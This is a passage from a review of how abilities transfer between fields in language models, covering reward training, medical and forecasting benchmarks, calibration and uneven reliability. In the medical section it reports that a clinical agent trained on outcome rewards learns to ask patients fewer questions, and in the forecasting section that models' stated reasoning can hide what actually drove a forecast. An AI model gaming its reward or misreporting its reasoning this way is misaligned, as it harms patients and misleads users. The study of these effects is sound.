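Language models judged all the replies, and the scores depend heavily on which model was the judge. Yin and colleagues first used Qwen2-72B, then had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the mathematics run 32.8 instead of 64.2 and the chat run 40.5 instead of 79.4, but the order of the runs stayed the same. They didn't have Gemini judge the raw model, so the two shares under Gemini are unknown. Judges may also favour long or heavily formatted replies, but the chat run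 kept its lead (77.0 to 62.8) after an adjustment for both. A judge model's preference for a reply over GPT-4's doesn't establish that the reply gives good advice.

When the model was trained with a checker, its scores on open-ended requests stayed low whichever questions it practised on. With the reward model, those scores rose as the training prompts became more like conversation. Mathematics and programming scores changed little with either the training method or the prompts. The model trained on chat prompts scored 79.2 on MATH500, although only 4.4% of its prompts involved mathematics or statistics, so in this experiment skills transferred better from conversation to mathematics than the other way round.

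Yin and colleagues also ran three mixtures of these recipes. Across all eight runs, the correlation between MATH500 and AlpacaEval scores is only 0.08. This is an extreme case of range restriction, because the mathematics scores lie within 3.4 points of each other. Still, someone who saw only those scores could not have guessed that one model would score 30 on AlpacaEval and another 61.

### Raw models and finished assistants

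Hu and colleagues found little transfer to knowledge tasks, while Yin and colleagues found a lot of transfer to conversation. The two groups measured different things, but they also started from different models. Hu and colleagues trained a model that already reasoned and answered questions. Yin and colleagues started with a raw model that often failed to end its replies. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of its replies ran on until they hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. Almost any training that rewards a finished answer would make such a model better at conversation.

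The timing of the gains supports this. The programming score fell from 58.5 to 7.3 after the first of 15 passes through the mathematics problems, rose to 81.1 after five, and then hardly changed. The AlpacaEval score went from 3.0 after one pass to 27.2 after five and 29.9 at the end. A separate run with only 1,000 chat requests reached 83.5 in programming. A model is unlikely to learn to program from so little. More plausibly, it already had the ability from its training text, and reinforcement learning taught it to use that ability when asked a question.

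Yin and colleagues also applied their recipes to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Mathematics training raised its programming score by less than 2 points. For each starting model, the table shows the gain on open-ended requests from mathematics training as a share of the gain from the chat run.

| Starting model | Share on Arena-Hard | Share on AlpacaEval |
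|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, raw | 71% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, raw | 59% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, already an assistant | 6% | 17% |

The Llama gains were 1.2 and 2.5 points. The last row is closest to the programmer's situation because she uses a finished assistant, but it is based on one small model. Most of the 71% looks like the one-time benefit of turning a text predictor into something that answers questions.

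Mathematics scores rose for more than one reason. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training cut the raw model's reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, and correct solutions in the wrong format from 1.8% to 0.6%. They counted endless repetition as a reasoning error, so part of the drop in reasoning errors may come from the model learning to stop.

Some of the improvement is probably greater reliability at things the model could already do. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter assistant on mathematics with ordinary verifiable rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500 with a single reply per problem rose from 71.0% to 76.2%. But when they took 64 replies to each problem and chose the most common answer, accuracy barely changed, from 82.6% before training to 82.2% after. The model could already find most of these answers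 before training, and now found them more often on the first attempt. This helps anyone who reads only one reply, but it gives no reason to expect new ability in another field.

Training on one skill can also damage a related one. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B, the finished version of Yin and colleagues' raw model, to find examples that disprove false theorems. Every theorem in the training set was false. After learning to imitate worked counterexamples, the model recognised none of 347 true theorems as true, compared with 27% before. Reinforcement learning repaired this, but how well depended on the reward. A model rewarded only for examples that made the theorem's conclusion false recognised 65% of the true theorems, while one that also received partial credit for meeting the theorem's conditions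 recognised 34%. Both solved half of the held-out counterexample problems, so a user could not have inferred this difference from their skill at finding counterexamples.

### Training on many fields

Developers can also train on checkable problems from more subjects. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 questions with verifiable answers from web pages on physics, chemistry, finance, the humanities and other fields. They had another model attempt each question eight times and dropped the questions it got right every time or never. Exact matching would reject a correct answer written in different units, such as 4.9 newton-metres instead of 4.9 joules, so they trained a small model to check answers.

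General-Reasoner, a version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained on a broad range of checkable problems, scored 62.8% on MMLU-Pro and 42.9% on GPQA, up from the raw model's 51.6% and 26.3%. Alibaba's own assistant version of the same raw model scored 61.8% and 41.7% without extended reasoning, so on these tests broad training on checkable problems did about as well as ordinary assistant training. Yin and colleagues measured a smaller GPQA gain of 6.6 points, from 43.4% to 50.0%, compared with 16.6 points in the first set of results. GPQA questions have four options, so a score of 26.3% is close to guessing, and the raw model evidently did much better when the prompt and scoring suited it.

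Training on a wider range of checkable problems did not make General-Reasoner better at open-ended requests. It scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard and 30.3 on AlpacaEval, nearly the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems, although it trained on 46 times as many questions. Broad training sets often leave out such requests. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), for instance, assembles problems from six domains (mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables), none of which involves advice.

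Training on several areas doesn't guarantee improvement in each, even on tests with definite answers. When Hu and colleagues trained a fourth copy of their small model on a mixture of all three areas, its programming score rose by 1.9 points, but its knowledge score fell by 2.2 and its mathematics score by 3.6. Ma and colleagues warn that training only on mathematics or code may not help elsewhere. They cite s1, a model whose mathematics scores rose greatly while its MMLU-Pro scores dropped by 4 to 6%. But s1 learnt by imitating worked solutions, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

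The evidence is firmer that verifiable-reward training carries over to new questions within the same field. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on mathematics, programming, database queries and general knowledge, including medical and legal questions. For a compressed version of each trained model, they calculated a lower bound on its accuracy on unseen questions from the same source as its training data. These bounds, which hold with 95% confidence, were 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy. Part of the gain in general knowledge may come from learning the answer format, because an answer counted only if the model put it inside a particular formatting command and it matched the known answer exactly. The bounds don't cover questions from a different field.

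### From small models to frontier systems

The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and most have eight billion or fewer. Zhu and colleagues note that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger. Transfer could be stronger in a larger model, because it has absorbed more medical text for better reasoning to draw on. Hu and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared small and large versions of the same models, but they tested only a few model families, and the format failures also affect those scores. DeepSeek's rule-trained model, which did very well on graduate-level science, is the best large-scale example. It started as a raw model, though, so some of its gains came from learning to answer questions.

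Frontier models also reason at length before they answer, whereas Yin and colleagues limited replies to about 3,000 tokens during training and didn't use extended reasoning. If the habit of checking a long argument is what carries over from mathematics, their experiments would understate the transfer.

Small models can still show that good mathematics doesn't require good performance elsewhere, since the same raw model reached nearly the same mathematics score with very different results in conversation. They can't show how far apart the two skills are in a particular commercial chatbot, because its developer has probably trained it on both. When Yin and colleagues trained their model first on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with the reward model, it scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, higher on both than with either kind of training alone. In the contingent world,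 the two scores would rise together because of this kind of combined training.

How precisely a direct test on medical questions can measure a model's accuracy depends on the number of questions. For a field outside the training data, Zhu and colleagues need fresh questions with known answers, and a standard bound then applies: with 95% confidence, the model's true accuracy is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2m}}$$

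below its score on $m$ randomly chosen questions. That margin is about 12 points for 100 questions and about 4 points for 1,000, however good the model is at mathematics.

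## Medicine and forecasting as test cases

Two of the programmer's questions, the choice of heart drug and the path of interest rates, fall in fields where researchers have tested language models directly. Both fields have some standard for grading answers, since doctors can write down what a good reply to a patient should contain, and anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed.

### General reasoning and medical training

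Medical exams no longer separate the best models. Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model, answered up to 86.5% of MedQA's exam questions correctly, about 19 points more than its predecessor, and later models have done better, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026). Researchers have therefore turned to open conversations. For HealthBench, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations. A model's score is the share of available points its replies earn. When OpenAI launched the benchmark in 2025, the best model scored 0.60 overall and 0.32 on a harder set of 1,000 conversations.

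Comparing a general model with a version given extra medical training can separate general skill from medical skill. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 19 medical tests with checkable answers and gave a smaller group open-ended tasks, with other language models judging the replies. It reports each model's win rate, a weighted average of how often that model beats the others.

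| General model | Medically trained model | Win rate, checkable tests | Win rate, open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 → 0.378 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 → 0.502 | – |
| Qwen3 30B | Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.559 → 0.552 | 0.413 → 0.476 |
| Qwen3 235B | Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.603 → 0.598 | 0.516 → 0.568 |

(Baichuan-M2's developers started from an older model, so the third row compares it with a newer general model of similar size.) Medical training improved the two Gemma models, which answer without long reasoning. The two Baichuan models did no better on the checkable tests than general models that reason at length, but they did better on open-ended tasks. This suggests that general reasoning can substitute for medical training on exam questions, but less well when a model has to advise someone, though two pairs of models are weak evidence.

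Letting the same model think for longer is the cleanest way to measure what reasoning adds. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a win rate of 0.577 at its medium reasoning setting and 0.587 at its high one, with improvements on nearly every test. Reasoning versions of models also usually beat the plain versions from the same family, but in the Ministral family they did worse on almost every test, and Warner and colleagues could not tell why.

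In medicine, reasoning helps most with calculation. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can pick out the relevant values from a patient's notes, recall the right formula and calculate, for example, how fast the kidneys clear a drug. *MEDCALC-R1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 got 74% of these right and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini 68%, against 40% for GPT-4o and 25% for HuatuoGPT-o1, a medically trained model. But smaller models that had learnt to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output did worse than ordinary models of the same size (25% against 39% at 32 billion parameters). Some of that gap may arise because Wang and colleagues cut off the open models' replies at 2,048 tokens, and reasoning models often need more.

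A three-billion-parameter model trained on medical calculations rose from 12% to 41% by imitating worked examples, then to 51% with a reward that checked both the formula and the result. On drug doses it scored 87.5%, compared with 57.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The dosage scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 questions and a lead of about 12. On scores that grade how severe an illness is, it got 9% and DeepSeek-R1 got 56%. Someone who had seen it calculate doses would have badly overestimated it on severity, although both tasks are medical calculations.

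Medical training data helps only if it resembles the task. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces MR-Bench, a test of clinical reasoning. Several medically trained models did worse on it than the general models they were built from, although the same training had raised their exam scores. The best general models scored about 60% on MR-Bench. By contrast, *MedPsy* (2026) describes two medical models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that both beat the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma on HealthBench. The paper used three judge models, which gave different scores but ranked the five models in the same order, so the HealthBench results are stronger evidence of how these models rank than of how good they are.

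General and medical gains are harder to separate in the large commercial models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for doctors' work. GPT-5 scored 46.2, GPT-5.2 45.9 and GPT-5.4 48.1, a gain of about two points across those releases. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside a workspace OpenAI built for clinicians, and doctors writing their own replies scored 43.7. The Decoder asks how much of the workspace's 11-point gain comes from the design of the benchmark, which OpenAI also made.

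OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model available to free users, matches the company's slower "Thinking" models on health tests. OpenAI credits both general advances and the work of doctors who have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, but it does not estimate how much each contributed.

Choosing between leading models is harder still, because their order depends on the kind of medical test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tests in *Medmarks* and eighth of twelve on the open-ended tasks. Warner and colleagues tabulate both win rates for ten models, and the rank correlation is only about 0.24. Range restriction again lowers the correlation, and with only ten models the true figure could be much higher or below zero. But if results on one kind of medical test predict results on the other this weakly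 among the leaders, a small lead in mathematics can't be a good guide to either.

### Questions without a right answer

The programmer could better judge whether to believe a particular answer if the chatbot recognised when it didn't know. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. They used MetaMedQA, which has 1,373 multiple-choice questions, some with no correct option or without the information needed to answer them. Models with expert-level exam scores often failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge, adjusted their confidence poorly and failed to identify unanswerable questions.

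Newer models may have improved, but the evidence is mixed. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano on the same questions, argues that Griot and colleagues treated several skills as one. A model might express more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones and still fail to notice when the right option is missing.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help models recognize when the correct answer is missing from the options. When Warner and colleagues let the gpt-oss models reason for longer, the models improved on almost every test. One of the two exceptions was a set of questions where the right response is "none of the above". Adding one more wrong option to a question also lowered most models' accuracy, which shouldn't happen if a model has learned the answer. However, models tended to write more when they got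 a question wrong, probably because harder questions prompt more reasoning. Unusually long reasoning therefore gives a chatbot's user a weak reason to check the result.

OpenAI reports that automated monitors flagged 71% fewer health replies for possible factual errors than two months earlier. The rate could have fallen from 7% to 2% or from 0.7% to 0.2%, so the figure shows improvement but not how far to trust a reply.

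### From the model's answer to the patient's decision

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Each person read medical scenarios from a set of ten, named a condition that might explain the symptoms, and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any source they liked.

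When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information.

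Some invented numbers show how these losses compound. Suppose that people describe their symptoms fully in 60% of conversations. The model then names the right condition 95% of the time, but only 30% of the time after an incomplete description. Suppose also that people pick the right condition out of the reply 60% of the time. The share who end up with it is

$$(0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.3)\times0.6=41\%.$$

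Making the model perfect on full descriptions would raise this by only 2 points. Having it ask enough questions to get a full description in 90% of conversations would raise it by 12. So a model's medical knowledge may no longer be what limits how much it helps people.

Verifiable-reward training could even make a model ask fewer questions. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a four-billion-parameter medical model on simulated patients. Before choosing an action, the model could request findings one at a time, with a small penalty for each. When the reward depended only on the outcome, the average reward often rose while the model stopped after a single question or failed in rare emergencies. Rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty improved results in the diagnostic task. The evidence on emergencies is weak because the diagnostic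 test contained only two high-risk cases, and real patients are less predictable than simulated ones. But the mechanism is easy to understand, because a model can raise its average reward by asking everyone fewer questions if most patients are not in danger.

Models also perform well on average but poorly in the worst cases on HealthBench. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that average scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was still a third lower, and models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. A study of 21 models in JAMA Network Open found that their reasoning was still limited at initial diagnosis, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*.

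Bean and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better with the same people. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant asks for missing context more reliably than older models, and doctors rated its replies above those that other doctors had written with unlimited time and web access. The doctors judged only the text of the replies, and nobody measured what patients did after reading them.

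A strong record in mathematics is a fair reason for the programmer to prefer a reasoning model to a plain one from the previous generation for her medical questions, but a poor reason to choose between two current leaders. She has to judge how good the chatbot is at medicine from medical tests, especially since training on mathematics barely changed medical scores in Hu and colleagues' controlled runs. Even good medical scores don't show how well a lay person does with the model's help, and no result here comes close to establishing the 95% that switching her father's heart drug would require. Of the three inferences, trusting a single medical answer because the model is good at mathematics has the least support, since the models in Griot's study were weakest at identifying which of their answers were doubtful.

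### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who puts a 70% chance on a rate cut scores $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$ if the cut comes and $(0.7-0)^2=0.49$ if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

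If the true chance of the event is $q$, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is smallest when $p=q$, so a forecaster does best by stating the chance she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21. One who says 95% averages 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50%, even though she favored the more likely outcome.

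The second term depends only on the questions. A forecaster who gives the true probability averages a Brier score of 0.21 on events with a 70% chance and 0.05 on events with a 95% chance, so Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

### Training a model on real outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as the reward in verifiable-reward training. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learnt to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and gave it yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, along with news headlines from before the forecast date. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a model that sees a question again after its outcome learns the outcome. The best version trained on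 10,000 real questions and about 100,000 program-generated ones, and averaged seven forecasts per question.

The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
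| 14B model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes closed 39% of the gap between the model and the market. The trained model also beat o1, which is probably ten to a hundred times larger, by a small but statistically significant margin. Someone who chose a forecaster by general strength would have picked o1 and got slightly worse forecasts.

Turtel and colleagues also found that the standard recipe for training on mathematics goes wrong on forecasts. The recipe, called GRPO, takes several replies to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that an event has a 10% chance and the model has produced two forecasts, 0% and 10%. If the event doesn't happen, their rewards are 0 and −0.01, and if it does, they are −1 and −0.81. After the division, the better forecast always gets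 +1 and the worse one −1. The 0% forecast is better nine times out of ten, so on average it gets

$$0.9\times1-0.1\times1=+0.8,$$

and the model learns to say 0%. Without the division, the 0% forecast gets $0.9\times0.005-0.1\times0.095=-0.005$, and the model learns to say 10%. The division throws away the size of the rare, large mistake.

The trained models behaved as predicted. With the standard recipe and no other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

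In a simulation, the trained model bought one share on every question, at the market price plus a cent, and made $52 on a stake of $433. Nearly all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were closer to 0% or 100%, its bets did no better than chance. If markets already price the programmer's rate cut, she should start from that price and give the chatbot's forecast the most weight when the price is near 50%.

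### How AI forecasters compare with people

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) cites research reporting that models trained with reinforcement learning can rival or surpass human forecasters on some prediction markets and open-ended questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) makes the more cautious claim that systems that search for news and reason about it have approached human accuracy on selected sets of questions.

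Xu and colleagues decline to combine results from different papers into one ranking, partly because a model may have seen the outcome of a past event in its training text or in a misdated article, and so only appear to have predicted it. Live tests such as ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments for AI systems avoid this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Another reason is that papers often leave out details of how the systems work. Results also depend on which people the models are compared with. Matching a typical forecaster is easier than matching the best ones, and in Turtel and colleagues' test the market was still well ahead of every model.

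Forecasting also involves several skills. The survey finds no proof that language models beat specialised statistical models at extending a series of numbers, such as past interest rates. In one study, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. Language models are more useful when the evidence is text, such as a central bank's announcements.

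### Why accuracy can rise while confidence becomes less reliable

When a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it says it is unsure instead. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore encourage guessing and give the model no incentive to report how unsure it is.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted a Brier score from the reward:

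$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. It is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. At $p=30\%$, honesty earns 0.09 and claiming 90% earns −0.27. Rewarding the Brier score alone would leave a loophole, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and get a perfect score.

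The researchers tried both rewards on a raw seven-billion-parameter model, once with mathematics problems and once with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Then they tested each version on other kinds of question, such as trivia, common sense and graduate-level science.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, same field | Calibration error, same field | Accuracy, other fields | Calibration error, other fields |
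|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None (raw model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | With calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Several paragraphs | None (raw model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | With calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy by 17 points in mathematics and by 5 elsewhere, but made the model's confidence less reliable outside mathematics. In the training field, calibration improved even with the plain right-or-wrong reward, apparently only because accuracy rose closer to the model's already high confidence. The model trained on paragraphs was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 0.37. These figures add up to 1, as they would if the model claimed near certainty every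 time.

The confidence a model states after training with the plain reward doesn't help a reader judge whether a single answer is right. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence 50% of the time, no better than chance. With the calibration reward, this rises to 69% in the training field and 68% elsewhere. The calibration reward lowered accuracy in the training field by at most about a point. Stating honest confidence partly carried over to other subjects, though an average error of 0.21 is still large.

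These results come from a small raw model, and nobody had trained the plain version to state its confidence. Commercial developers may do more. Prompting the plain version to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error in other fields only from 0.46 to 0.39.

The problem extends to models that developers train specifically to forecast. Sarfati and colleagues studied an eight-billion-parameter forecaster whose stated confidence was too high. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity gave much better estimates of whether a forecast would prove right, so that activity contained information about the model's reliability that its stated confidence didn't reflect. Users of commercial chatbots can't run such a classifier. The model's written reasoning was also an imperfect guide. When the researchers removed an article that had strongly influenced a forecast, in 23%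 of cases the forecast changed but the reasoning didn't. A persuasive argument for a forecast is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The programmer needs the mathematics record less in forecasting than in medicine. Every forecast can eventually be checked, so a scored history on questions like hers is better evidence both of which model is stronger and of how good a model is. General reasoning gives some forecasting ability, since the untrained 14B model scored better than 0.25, but not enough for o1 to outrank a much smaller model trained on outcomes. For a single forecast, she needs to know whether she can take the stated probability at face value. If a chatbot with a calibration error of 0.21, all of it overconfidence, puts the chance of a rate cut at 90%, she should read that as about 69%. If waiting to renew her mortgage pays off only when the chance is above 80%, she should not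 wait.

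## Uneven reliability within a single model

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzle tests for AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best score among the leading language models was 0.5%. Someone who picked that model because it ranked first would have been right about the ranking, but the model would still have failed almost everything in the test.

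Correlations between benchmarks do not reveal such a gap. The ADeLe Team, researchers who build scales for measuring AI abilities, point out that factor analysis finds only abilities on which models differ. If every model of a generation lacks an ability, that ability explains none of the variation between them, so no factor for it appears.

### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), who ran a randomised experiment with 758 people at Boston Consulting Group. According to the summary *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write prompts.

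One set of 18 small tasks, about inventing a product and bringing it to market, was inside the frontier, where GPT-4 does well. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work more than 40% higher in quality than consultants without it. Among those using GPT-4, consultants who had been below average improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

Another task, a business case whose answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with interviews, lay outside the frontier. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right. In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0% and 70.6% did, 19 percentage points lower on average.

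Those 19 points come from a single task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong. In One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, one of the researchers writes that such a task was hard to find and that GPT-4's answer was wrong but convincing. So the experiment shows that these tasks exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. MIT Sloan quotes the lead author's finding that the frontier was not obvious even to highly skilled workers.

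Later experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks suggest that better models don't solve this by themselves. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports that models working alone produced steadily better work as training compute increased, while the quality of work people produced with a model's help stayed flat across model generations. The paper attributes this to people stopping once the work seems good enough.

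### A formal model of the gaps

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows how an AI model's good average performance can mislead a user who can't see where its weak spots are. Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that varies randomly along the line, so that the difference between the answers to two tasks a distance $d$ apart has mean zero and variance $d$.

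The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points on the line, on average $\lambda$ of them per unit of length. Between two known points it guesses by drawing a straight line from one to the other. If the gap between them has length $X$ and the task lies $d$ from one end, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{d\,(X-d)}{X}.$$

In a gap of length 8, the error is 0.875 at a distance of 1 from either end and 2 in the middle. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5. The average error over a gap of length $X$ is $X/6$. Two similar tasks can therefore have very different errors if they fall on opposite sides of a known point.

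If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8, the average gap is 5. But the long gaps take up 80% of the line, so a task picked at random falls in one of them 80% of the time, and the average gap around a task is $0.2\times2+0.8\times8=6.8$. Someone who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 would accept the AI if they used the average of 5, but should refuse it because the average around a task is 6.8. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points fall at random, the average gap around a task is exactly twice the average gap, so the error on a benchmark that takes one question from each gap is half the error that users encounter.

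This result assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly along the line. But developers train hardest on what people ask most, so everyday questions may fall mainly in short gaps. The benchmark might then be too pessimistic, and its warning applies best to unusual questions.

Gans also asks what a user can learn from checking answers. She starts with an expected error for every task. When she checks the answer at task $x'$, her expectation for another task $x$ changes by

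$$\frac{k(x,x')}{k(x',x')+\sigma_n^2}\times(\text{observed error}-\text{expected error at }x'),$$

where $k(x,x')$ is how closely she thinks errors at the two tasks go together and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise in her checking. If $k$ is 1 for a task with itself and 0.6 for a neighbouring task, and the noise is 0.5, the fraction is 0.4. An answer that is better than expected by one unit then lowers her expected error next door by 0.4. The fraction does the same job as the transfer coefficient.

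In one of his main results, Gans sets $k$ to zero for tasks further apart than a fixed distance. If mathematics and medicine are that far apart, the programmer's record of solved equations does not change her beliefs about heart drugs. A user who then relies on the AI only where she has checked it may never find out that it has improved elsewhere.

But setting $k$ to zero rules out trust transfer by assumption, and the rest of the model allows some. A user who doesn't know $\lambda$ can learn about it from success anywhere on the line. Many right answers in mathematics suggest that known points are dense, and if the density is the same everywhere, she should expect smaller errors in medicine too. That supports a level inference. Once she knows $\lambda$, though, the positions of the known points in mathematics give her no information about their positions in medicine. She therefore can't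 tell from her mathematics record whether the question about her father's two drugs falls in a long gap.

### Strong language, weak planning

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues measured where six models from Google and OpenAI are strong and weak. They had two language models rate 19,535 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability a question requires. They then used each of the six models' right and wrong answers to estimate its level on eight abilities. The table gives averages over the six models.

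| Ability | Estimated level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

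Object permanence is the ability, which infants develop, to keep track of things that are out of sight. On a question that requires level 2 in both language and object permanence, these models are 2.02 above the requirement in language and 1.71 below it in object permanence. Prunty and colleagues combine such margins with a rule close to "the weakest link decides". The rule gives −1.04 here, where a plain average would give +0.16, so strong language ability does little to make up for weak object permanence.

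Accuracy varies much less across abilities than the estimated levels do. Most questions need several abilities at once, and the three weakest abilities are the hardest to distinguish with this method. The ranking of the abilities is more reliable than the gaps between their estimated levels, although the low accuracy on object permanence suggests a real weakness.

All six models had nearly the same profile, and levels varied far more across abilities than across models. A general factor describes how models differ from each other, so if they share the same strengths and weaknesses, one factor can account for most of their differences even though every model is jagged. This answers an objection from the ADeLe Team, who find it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and are also jagged. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level of the six and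 was far ahead in planning, at 4.25 against 2.37 for the runner-up, but object permanence and instrumental reasoning were among its weakest abilities.

Reliability also varies within one field. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. On METR's original set of tasks, mostly software work, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The two figures would be the same if length alone determined success. They differ by a factor of almost eleven, so the model fails some half-hour tasks but completes others that take a skilled person nearly five hours. If the log odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of length, the 95% horizon would be only about two minutes, though this extrapolates well beyond the two measured points. Newer models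 have much longer horizons.

### The same question in different words

A model's reliability can differ even between two wordings of the same question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, had a language model rewrite questions from six benchmarks and kept the versions that other models judged equivalent. Human readers agreed with those judgments about 97% of the time. Each question typically had seven to ten wordings, and about twenty models answered all of them.

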